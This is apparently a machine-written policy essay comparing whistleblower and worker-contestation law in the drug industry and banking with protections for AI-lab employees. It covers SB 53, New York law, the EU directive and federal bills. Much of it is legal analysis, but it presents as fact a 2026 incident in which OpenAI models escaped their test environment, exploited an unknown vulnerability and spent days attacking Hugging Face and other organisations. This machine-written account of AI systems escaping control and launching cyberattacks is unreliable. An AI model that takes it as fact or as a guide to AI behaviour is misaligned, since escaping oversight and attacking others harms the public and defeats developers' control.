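# Whistleblowing and Worker Contestation in the Drug Industry and Banking as Precedent for AI Lab Employees

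## What workers in drug companies, banks and AI labs have asked for

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing or danger by a current or former insider to someone who may be able to stop it, such as a manager, regulator, court, legislator or newspaper. Worker contestation is broader and includes any effort by employees to challenge or change an employer's decision, whether or not the decision is unlawful. Examples are strikes, petitions and refusing to work on a project. Employees of drug companies and banks have done both for decades. In the past few years, employees of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have started to do the same. Some of what they ask for is already law in the two older industries.

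### Disclosing and contesting

In the drug industry, Dinesh Thakur told the US Food and Drug Administration in 2005, after leaving the generic drug maker Ranbaxy, that the company had invented test data for its medicines. Eight years later a Ranbaxy subsidiary pleaded guilty to federal crimes, and the company agreed to pay $500 million. In banking, Howard Wilkinson, who ran Danske Bank's trading unit in the Baltic states, wrote to executives in Copenhagen in December 2013 that the Estonian branch was knowingly dealing with criminals. In AI, two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives to warn that security around the company's models was inadequate, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026), a report by New York Times journalists. The executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible so that the models could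 come out on time. Months later the models escaped from their test environment and attacked other organisations.

Workers engaged in contestation, by contrast, have objected to legal conduct, such as closing a factory, running a bank branch with too few tellers or training a larger AI model. In November 2011 staff at a Novartis factory in Nyon, Switzerland, went on strike against the company's plan to close it, and Novartis dropped the plan two months later. In December 2023 employees of a Wells Fargo branch in Albuquerque voted to join a union, hoping for better pay and staffing. In July 2026 about a thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed an open letter to the US government (Washenko, 2026, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*). They wanted the government to slow AI development so that safety and security measures could catch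 up, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

The two OpenAI employees disclosed information, while the thousand signatories applied pressure without revealing a secret. The main reason to distinguish the two is that the law treats them differently. Whistleblower statutes create protected disclosures, which are reports that an employer may not punish a worker for making. Retaliation is any harm done to a worker because of a report, including dismissal, demotion and harassment. Labour law may protect contestation like the signatories'. Where it doesn't, workers rely on their numbers, since a company cannot easily dismiss a thousand people.

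Real cases often mix the two. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, and they then wrote to the company's oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni defended the freedom to disagree openly and to consult outside experts in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and asked for clear internal procedures. They were arguing about how the company should run itself, but also warning that frightened staff make its products less safe. Raising concerns had also been part of their work. Concerns that people raise as part of their ordinary job are duty speech, which includes much of what safety staff at an AI lab have to say.

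### Who supervises the employer

In the United States, nobody may sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it. FDA inspectors can enter a factory and go through its records, the manufacturer must report serious unexpected side effects within fifteen days, and the agency can withdraw an approval. A bank needs a charter before it opens. Federal and state examiners then visit regularly and read any records they ask for. They can remove a bank's executives, close it, or order it to stop an "unsafe or unsound" practice. Supervisors in Britain and the European Union have broadly similar powers. The rules in both industries also create accountable posts, jobs whose holder has a personal legal duty to certify, refuse or report. An EU drug maker, for instance, cannot release a batch of medicine until a "qualified person" has certified it.

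This supervision gives whistleblowers an official to report to, who can visit a company accused of inventing its data and ask for the originals. It also makes dangerous conduct illegal. Because a rule requires drug companies to report side effects, hiding one is a violation, and a chemist or doctor who speaks up about it is protected even by a law that covers only people who report violations.

As of December 2026, no US body holds comparable powers over AI labs, though this is less clear-cut than it was a year earlier. The closest equivalent to the FDA is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It tests frontier models under agreements with their developers but has no authority to restrict them, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out. Its political independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)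 reported in November 2026 that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. By then the centre was called CAISSI.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. It could hardly have authorised them, because, as Just Security explains, a permit system would need an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

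Ten days later, the Commerce Department still used export controls, which regulate what foreigners may obtain, to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Access to Fable 5 returned after nineteen days of private negotiation, and the Atlantic Council notes that the public has never seen the criteria. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the government reportedly approved the release in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime that is voluntary in name only.

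The think tank opposes the administration, but it seems correct on the narrow point that the US government can hold up a release when it wants to. That is still less than the FDA does, since the FDA works from a statute and published standards and can demand records from an unwilling company. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the AI framework was still unpublished in mid-October, though Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two sources are not independent. An employee who wanted to report that a model fell short of the framework would have had no public text to compare it with.

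The other measures are promises. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Under deadlines set in December, the companies are to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Banks hire outside auditors too, but government examiners also inspect the banks.

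For now, AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. Congress may change this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills, none of which is law, that would each put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI in October to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on its models until independent oversight exists.

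### The laws, by date

There is no single federal whistleblower law in the United States. Legislators have added protections one industry at a time, and in finance they did so late. The collapse of the energy company Enron led to one statute and the 2008 financial crisis to another, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount. These are the laws that matter most for the comparison with AI labs:

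- 1863: the US False Claims Act, revived in 1986, lets a private person (the relator) bring a qui tam suit, a lawsuit on the government's behalf for a share of the money recovered.
- 1998: the UK Public Interest Disclosure Act protects workers who disclose crimes, breaches of legal duties or dangers to health and safety.
- 2002: the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report fraud.
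- 2010: the US Dodd-Frank Act set up reward programmes in finance, in which an agency pays a tipster a share of the penalties that the tip produced.
- 2019: the EU Whistleblower Directive makes member states protect people who report breaches of EU law in many fields.
- 2025: California's SB 53 protects some AI-lab employees who report catastrophic risks.

Only the British and Californian laws on this list clearly cover a danger that breaks no rule, and the Californian law, SB 53, has a high threshold. SB 53 did not yet exist in June 2024, when a group of AI-lab employees published their own demands.

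### The Right to Warn letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is an open letter of 4 June 2024 from thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies. Seven gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. The seventh, who still worked at Google DeepMind, was the only current employee to sign by name. The six anonymous signatories were four current and two former OpenAI employees. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Eleven of the thirteen signatories came from OpenAI, so the letter is better evidence about that company than about the industry.

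The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles. First, a company should not make or enforce gag clauses that forbid workers from criticising it over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding money they have already earned. (Kokotajlo risked losing equity worth about $1.7 million by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, according to Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student.) Second, the company should set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent organisation with the right expertise. Third, it should support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise risks with those bodies and the public as long as they protect trade secrets.

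Under the fourth principle, which goes furthest, the company should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories accept that employees should first try an adequate anonymous process once one exists, but until then they want employees to stay free to go to the public. Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank offer less, since they protect reports to supervisors and public authorities but not to newspapers. The first two principles are more ordinary, and ask employers to grant voluntarily what bank employees already have by law. Sarbanes-Oxley obliges the audit committees of listed companies to take anonymous complaints about accounting, and US securities rules bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to block tips to the regulator.

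The letter argues that employees need voluntary commitments from AI companies because whistleblower law does not protect them adequately. It says that AI companies know things outsiders do not about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. The companies have only weak obligations to share this information with governments, none to share it with the public, and strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. So long as no government oversees them effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements prevent employees from speaking to anyone except the company. Ordinary whistleblower protections do not help because they focus on illegal activity, while "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated".

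The argument depends mostly on its last step, which is largely correct for the United States. Federal law does protect warnings about lawful dangers if they disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. But this statute covers only government employees, as Sayidali and colleagues explain. Protections for private-sector workers generally apply to reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. Among the states, Sayidali and colleagues single out New York as an exception because it doesn't limit protection to reports of violations. Gantt reads the existing law in much the same way.

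An AI lab's conduct may be illegal even if it is not yet specifically regulated. In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped AI agents spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI, and the state of California then sued. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on general state laws, including the one on unfair business practices. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If the court agrees, the conduct was unlawful even though no rule told AI labs how to secure a test. But Sayidali and colleagues, who consider almost exactly this case, conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who reported the risk to a government body beforehand.

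### The steps a worker takes

Workers in all three industries who see something alarming face roughly the same decisions, though not always in the same order. They have to judge whether the law protects their concern at all. They then turn to an internal channel, such as a manager, hotline, compliance office or board committee, and have to work out which documents they may keep, copy or show to a lawyer. If the company does nothing, they can go to a regulator or a court, and in some fields can claim a reward for doing so. Some go on to legislators, the press or the public. The employer can retaliate at any point, and the worker may then have to prove that the report was the reason. Workers can do most of this alone, or they can look for colleagues willing to sign a petition, form a union or stop work.

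## Deciding whether a concern is one the law protects

Most US employees work "at will", so their employers can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Whistleblower statutes make exceptions, but each protects only certain people who report on certain subjects to certain recipients.

### Violations and dangers

Most of these statutes use a violation test, which protects workers who report that their employer has broken a law or regulation. Fewer use a danger test, which protects workers who warn of serious harm even if their employer has broken no rule. According to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide for lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, US government employees can report a "substantial and specific danger" under such a test, and Illinois applies similar wording to workers in every industry. Railway workers are also protected when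 they report a "hazardous safety or security condition", as Bullock and Arnold (2025) note in comments for the same institute.

A violation test is easier to apply than a danger test, because the worker can compare what the company did with a written rule instead of having to predict harm. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told the Washington Post that too few officers were patrolling a busy highway and that accidents had increased. The government dismissed her. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that, for a danger test, judges should look at how probable the harm is, how soon it would come and how bad it would be. Harm that could occur only under speculative or improbable conditions does not count. Chambers got her job back the next year.

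This is a problem for AI safety researchers, since many of their warnings concern enormous harms of uncertain probability that may be years away. Under the Chambers factors, a tester who warns that a particular agent will probably break out of next week's experiment would have a fairly strong case, while a colleague who warns that the company's whole research programme could end in disaster would have a much weaker one, even if the second warning matters more.

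Under either test, the worker does not have to be right. Most modern statutes require only a "reasonable belief". According to *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), this means that the worker must sincerely believe the report, and that a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe it in the same circumstances. (Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, or AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI-lab insiders.) The standard therefore rises with expertise. An engineer who knows that an alarming test result came from a software bug is not protected just because the result would have frightened a layperson. But an engineer who draws a sensible conclusion from incomplete evidence stays protected even if the conclusion turns out to be wrong. By contrast, until 2022, private-sector workers in New York lost their protection if their employer turned out not to have broken any law.

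### Six kinds of fraud

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the main whistleblower law for listed companies, uses a violation test with a closed list. It covers conduct that the employee reasonably believes to be:

- mail fraud
- wire fraud, which means fraud by telephone, e-mail or other electronic communication
- bank fraud
- securities fraud
- a breach of any rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets
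- a breach of any federal law on fraud against shareholders

Danger to the public is not on the list, so employees with safety concerns have tried to present them as fraud, with mixed results. Two employees of Parexel, a listed company that runs clinical trials for drug makers, reported that colleagues were recording false trial data. In 2011 the Labor Department's review board let their case go ahead, holding that they did not have to prove every element of a fraud or show that shareholders had already lost money. An engineer at AECOM, also a listed company, complained that a colleague was approving fire-safety designs without proper review. He argued that this exposed the company to liability and so deceived its shareholders, but in 2014 a federal appeals court found that link too remote for a reasonable belief in shareholder fraud. The Parexel complaint was closer to fraud because the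 company sells data, whereas unsafe engineering work may not involve fraud at all.

A less familiar statute, section 1831j of title 12 of the US Code, also protects bank employees who tell a federal banking regulator or the Attorney General about a possible violation of any law, gross mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Congress has already applied a danger test to private employees in one industry, although the statute does not cover reports made only to a manager. Employees of federal contractors have a similar law. Both laws are exceptions to the general account by Sayidali and colleagues, in which the federal danger test covers only government employees. Some AI labs sell to federal agencies, so their staff may be able to use the contractor law, but it is unclear whether it would cover a danger unrelated to the government contract.

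### Drug safety as a billing problem

No federal statute protects drug-company employees specifically for reporting an unsafe medicine. Food workers have had such protection since 2011 under the Food Safety Modernization Act, which covers people who make, pack or transport food. That law protects a worker at an infant-formula plant who reports contamination to the FDA, but not a worker at an antibiotics plant who makes the same report. A 2008 law protecting people who make consumer products also excludes medicines.

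Some state laws fill part of the gap by protecting workers who report violations of FDA rules. At the federal level, drug-industry workers have relied instead on the False Claims Act, which allows qui tam suits over false claims for government money. Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, buy a large share of American medicines. If a company sells them a drug based on invented test results, an employee can argue that the resulting bills were false. The Act also forbids retaliation against people who try to stop such fraud.

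The argument works best when the safety problem affects what the government pays for. In 2014 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by a pharmacist who had worked for Omnicare, a pharmacy company that repackaged medicines. He alleged that it had broken FDA rules meant to keep penicillin from contaminating other drugs. The court held that breaking those rules did not by itself make Omnicare's bills to Medicare and Medicaid false, because the programs only required the drugs to have FDA approval, and they did.

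A claim can also fail because the false statement was not material, meaning that it had no natural tendency to influence the government's decision to pay. In 2016 the Supreme Court added that if the government pays in full while knowing that the company broke a requirement, that is "very strong evidence" that the requirement was not material.

Two former Merck virologists, Stephen Krahling and Joan Wlochowski, lost a case under this rule. Around 2001, they had worked on tests of the mumps part of Merck's measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. In a suit filed in 2010, they alleged that the laboratory had manipulated the tests to make the vaccine appear at least 95% effective, in part by adding rabbit antibodies that inflated the results. Merck denied wrongdoing. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that buys vaccines for many American children, learned of the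 allegations and went on buying and recommending the vaccine. A federal judge ruled for Merck in 2023 and an appeals court agreed in 2024, both without having to decide whether the virologists were right about the tests.

The CDC's purchases seem to be weaker evidence about materiality than the courts' rule suggests. Until 2022 Merck made the only mumps vaccines on sale in the United States, so the agency could have considered the allegations serious and still had no other vaccine to buy. Similarly, if an agency knew that an AI lab had overstated a model's safety but kept using the model because no other was as good, an employee's qui tam suit would be at risk of failing on materiality. But an employee who loses on materiality can still be protected from retaliation, because that protection depends on what the employee reasonably believed.

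The law may not protect a drug employee who objects to something legal. Grace Pierce, a doctor at Ortho Pharmaceutical in New Jersey, opposed developing a diarrhoea medicine for infants and old people because it contained a large dose of saccharin, which some scientists then suspected of causing cancer. She refused to work on it, lost her role on the project and resigned. In 1980 the state's Supreme Court held that companies may not dismiss people for reasons that violate "a clear mandate of public policy", but that Pierce had shown only a difference of medical opinion. The judges worried that research would become chaotic if each doctor could stop a project for reasons of conscience. They also pointed out that Ortho could not test the drug on people until the FDA had reviewed it. An AI lab usually has no such reviewer, so this part of the court's reasoning does not apply there.

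### California's two laws

Most employees of frontier AI companies work in California. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who have "reasonable cause to believe" that they are disclosing a violation of a federal, state or local law or regulation. They can report to a government agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The section does not protect reports of danger alone, and it leaves out contractors. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the exclusion of contractors as a serious gap, because labs often use them for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

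SB 53, in force since January 2026, added a danger test for some AI-lab staff. The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places extra duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers covered by the state and EU frontier laws.

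The danger test protects only a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The scope of this definition is uncertain. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can be a critical safety incident, so the definition might cover everyone who works on information security. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a court could also limit it to the safety team, or even to the team members who deal with catastrophic risks. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition unprecedented. The San Francisco Public Press reports that a panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. Lawmakers bargained with industry in the weeks before passage, and the final text protects far fewer people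 than the panel wanted.

The covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

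- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A model that helps terrorists plan a bombing with ordinary explosives would therefore fall outside the definition, however many people the bomb might kill. A large cyberattack directed by a human would also fall outside it. The 50-person threshold is also hard to apply, because a tester may have good evidence that a model is dangerous without knowing whether an accident would hurt five people or five hundred. New York's law has no such threshold, and the Institute for Law & AI fears that California's will discourage people from reporting.

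Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic danger or breaches of SB 53. Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, the company must give the employee who made a report monthly updates and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except any accused of wrongdoing. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An employee whose sincere concern lacks reasonable cause can therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and dismisses them.

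SB 53 may matter more for the duties it imposes than for its danger test. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, and materially false statements about catastrophic risk are illegal. Breaking any of these rules violates California law, so section 1102.5 protects every employee who reports it, including those outside the safety team.

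This also gives companies an incentive to write vague frameworks, which give employees less to report. Bullock and Arnold had warned California's panel that protecting reports only when a company breaks its own policies would favor companies with weak policies. Lawmakers did not adopt that limit, but part of the incentive remains. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls xAI's framework "barebones" but says it complies with the law.

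### New York, Britain and the European Union

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law is the broadest of the American laws that plainly apply to AI labs. Since January 2022 it has protected employees, former employees and many independent contractors who report a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The law is not specific to AI, and its protection does not depend on the worker's job or the number of possible victims. Ganz and Koch recommend it as the model for AI legislation. But it mostly helps people who work in New York, and most lab staff work elsewhere.

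British law is similarly broad about danger. It covers a worker who reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is likely to be at risk and that disclosing this is in the public interest. This is useful to staff at Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London.

The EU Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. Before then, it covered only some AI-related matters, such as product safety and privacy, according to law firm Cleary Gottlieb's overview *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026). The directive uses a violation test, but it defines "breach" broadly enough to include conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without strictly breaking it. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A lab that ignores a serious danger may be breaking that duty, so an employee in the EU can often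 report the danger as a violation. The directive also protects contractors, job applicants and volunteers.

Since November 2025, people have been able to send anonymous reports to the EU's AI Office through an online tool. Protection against retaliation, however, comes from member states' national laws. A researcher with a Californian employment contract could report to the AI Office and gain little from the directive if their employer then dismissed them.

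### The bills in Congress

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. The most protective is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced with colleagues from both parties on 15 May 2025. It covers current and former employees and contractors who tell regulators, Congress or their own superiors about:

- a violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI
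- a company's failure to "appropriately respond" when its AI poses a substantial and specific danger to national security or to the public's health or safety
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI

The last category would cover the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about the security of the company's models, if the weaknesses they saw could have let an outsider obtain a model.

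Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to remove the words about an appropriate response. They argue that a worker would have to prove both that a danger exists and that the company dealt with it badly, and that an employer could cite any token response in its defence. They somewhat overstate the burden, because the bill protects a worker who reasonably believes that the failure occurred. The wording still causes a timing problem. A tester who finds a danger on Monday and tells a manager on Tuesday reports it before the company has had a chance to respond, so there may be no failure to report yet. The bill also leaves out violations of state law, although state laws contain the only AI-specific safety rules that apply to most American labs.

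In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly the same protections as Grassley's bill. The House approved its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate's version failed to reach the floor, as the watchdog group POGO reported in September, so the amendment would probably have to be added in negotiations between the two chambers. Those negotiations were still going on in early December, when The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) that lawmakers were weighing what else to include. Grassley's original bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

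In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a much larger proposal, the Great American AI Act. It would protect only employees who report violations of federal law. Bullock thinks this protection adds little, since California already protects such reports, and says that Trahan's office has shown some willingness to change the provision. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that by August Suhas Subramanyam, one of the draft's co-sponsors, wanted a committee to take up AI legislation in September with new language on containing models.

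Grassley's bill has no clause that would displace state law. The Great American AI Act would, for three years, block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. General laws, including section 1102.5 and New York's section 740, would survive, but SB 53 probably would not. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the effect would probably be greatest on SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office promises in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) to preserve general "labor and workplace protections" and describes the draft as raising the state AI laws to national standards.

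This doesn't settle what would happen to SB 53's whistleblower section, which is in the Labor Code but applies only to AI developers. If a court held that the new act displaced it, safety staff in California would lose their danger test and the anonymous channel. They would gain a federal right to report violations, but they can already report most of those.

### What a stock market listing changes

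Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026), so its employees can now use section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley. Employees of AI labs that belong to listed companies, such as Google and Meta, could already do so, at least in the United States. Coverage of subsidiaries was once much less certain. Gitau and colleagues recount that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of a listed company, before Congress amended the law in 2010. The Supreme Court has since extended the protection to employees of a listed company's contractors.

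Securities law also applies to companies that are not listed. A private company can defraud its investors, and a separate law, Dodd-Frank, protects people who report that to the SEC. But a listed company must tell the public far more, in its prospectus, annual reports and announcements of major events, and an employee may know that any of these statements is false.

Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees only when they report something investors would care about. If Anthropic told investors that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release, an employee who knew it had skipped the tests could reasonably report securities fraud. If the company ran the tests, found a danger, described it accurately to investors and released the model anyway, there would be no deception to report. Companies usually describe their risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.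 A candid warning to shareholders makes a Sarbanes-Oxley claim harder, even if the public remains in danger.

### Three concerns at an AI lab

The table applies these laws to three employees. The first tests models and foresees that an agent will escape from its test environment. The second knows that a published statement about catastrophic risk is false. The third objects to a product launch that breaks no law. The answers assume that each employee works where the law applies and reports to a recipient the law allows.

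| Law | Tester foresees an escape | Published safety statement is false | Objection to a lawful launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Only if the test seems to break a law, including SB 53 | Yes | No |
| California, SB 53 danger test | Yes, if the harm could pass the threshold | Only if it conceals a catastrophic danger | Only if the launch poses a catastrophic danger |
| New York, section 740 | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes, if it seems to break a law or conceals such a danger | Only if it poses such a danger |
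| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, if the lab seems to neglect its AI Act duties | Probably, if it concerns those duties | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, listed companies | Only if the company misled investors about it | Yes, if it would mislead investors | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Yes, if the company fails to respond appropriately | Only if it breaks federal law or forms part of such a failure | Only if the company ignores a substantial and specific danger |
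| Great American AI Act (draft) | Only if it breaks federal AI law | Probably, under the draft's transparency rules | No |

The tester's case closely resembles OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which a model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation used a previously unknown software vulnerability to break out of its test environment. A tester who foresaw this could point to two of the pathways listed in SB 53, because the model evaded its developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without human oversight. But the tester would also have needed reasonable cause to believe, before anything had happened, that an escape could badly hurt more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. That seems arguable for a model skilled at hacking, but far from certain. A contractor doing the same test would have had no protection under SB 53.

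The tester could also have reported a violation. If OpenAI's published framework promised secure testing and the company was not providing it, section 1102.5 would apply. California's lawsuit over the attack may also help the next tester because, even if the state loses, an employee who reports similar conduct can more easily show a reasonable belief that it is illegal.

An employee who knows of a false statement has the best protection. SB 53 made some false claims about safety illegal, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. At a listed company, securities law may cover the same statement. In 2024 a federal judge allowed the SEC to pursue a fraud claim against SolarWinds, a listed software company, over the description of security practices on its website, though the agency dropped the case the following year. A false statement about something other than catastrophic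 risk, such as a filter that protects children, would fall outside SB 53 but might still break general laws against deceiving consumers.

An employee who objects to a lawful launch is in much the same position as Grace Pierce was in 1980. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. California protects such an objection only if the employee can connect it to a violation or a catastrophic risk. In New York, the employee could rely on a serious danger to children's health, but a belief that the product was unwise or premature would still not be enough.

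### How broad the protection should be

The main argument against a broad law is that it could protect people who leak valuable or dangerous information. The Institute for Law & AI's guide gives an extreme example. If the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could hire a competitor's employee to obtain the competitor's model weights or training methods, and the employee could claim to be a whistleblower. Companies would then have less reason to invest in research. A detailed public warning that a model can help make a weapon might also show others how to do it.

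Both objections are mainly about who receives the information, so lawmakers can answer them without removing the danger test. The guide suggests protecting only reports to a government office or hotline that can keep secrets securely. Federal trade-secret law similarly gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee in New York who warns officials about a danger that breaks no law may therefore be protected from dismissal under state law but still risk a lawsuit for revealing a trade secret. A federal danger test would need to extend the immunity to such warnings.

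Restricting who can receive a warning does not answer the worry behind the Pierce decision, that a danger test lets every employee who loses an argument claim legal protection. Safety researchers often disagree about which models are dangerous, and some of those who lose the argument will sincerely believe that the company has made a terrible mistake. Requiring a reasonable belief and a specific danger excludes some of these claims, but only after a dispute that may be long and expensive. The company can still reject the warning and release the model, as long as it does not punish the employee who gave it. New York has accepted the risk of such claims in every industry since 2022, and the risk seems modest for companies whose own staff warn of catastrophe.

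## Raising the concern inside the company

Employees with a concern usually tell their manager first. The Ethics Resource Center (2010), a US research group, found that the company hotline is one of the last places they go. Most people who go to a regulator have also tried the company. *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020) cites an SEC figure that 83% of insiders who won whistleblower awards had first raised the matter internally, though the share may be lower among tipsters in general. Most of the drug-industry relators whom researchers have interviewed also went to the company first.

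### From the manager to the board

An employee's manager can often fix a problem within a day, but is a poor person to report it to if the manager caused it or must ignore it to meet a deadline. The employee can then go to the compliance office, the legal or personnel department, or a hotline, which may be a phone number, a web form or an email address. More than 90% of the large US companies in Soltes's sample paid an outside firm to run their hotline.

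The company then has to decide what kind of report it has received. At Barclays in 2016, a whistleblowing team in the compliance department registered each report and decided whether it counted as whistleblowing. The team passed the report to investigators, the personnel department or other compliance staff, and told senior managers about serious cases. It could try to identify an anonymous employee only if it found the allegations both false and malicious. This account comes from the *Final Notice* (2018) sent to the bank's chief executive by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks.

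Listed companies in the United States must also provide a route to the board. Section 301 of Sarbanes-Oxley, now part of the US Code's *Audit requirements* (2019), requires the board's audit committee to set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting and auditing, including a way for employees to raise concerns confidentially and anonymously. Committee members must be independent directors who take no other fees from the company. They can hire their own lawyers at the company's expense, so an accusation against the finance chief does not have to go through that executive's staff. Stock exchanges cannot list a company that breaks these rules.

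Section 301 sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't require anyone to tell the employee what happened. Google's parent company and Meta already had to provide this channel, and Anthropic has had to since its listing. But the section covers only accounting and auditing, so it gives a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous no right to reach the audit committee.

Reporting to the committee anonymously is safer for employees, but it may not help much either. According to the University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010), audit committee members found anonymous allegations less credible than identical named ones, and often chose not to investigate them. The difference was larger when the allegation threatened the members' own reputations.

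### How well hotlines work

To test company hotlines, Soltes drew a random sample of 250 large and medium-sized listed US companies and sent nearly all of them four written inquiries about possible accounting manipulation, bribery, harassment and discrimination, about a thousand messages over two months. He had planned to telephone as well, but the people taking the calls recorded the same story in different ways, and one company's line cut him off twice, after 11 and 13 minutes.

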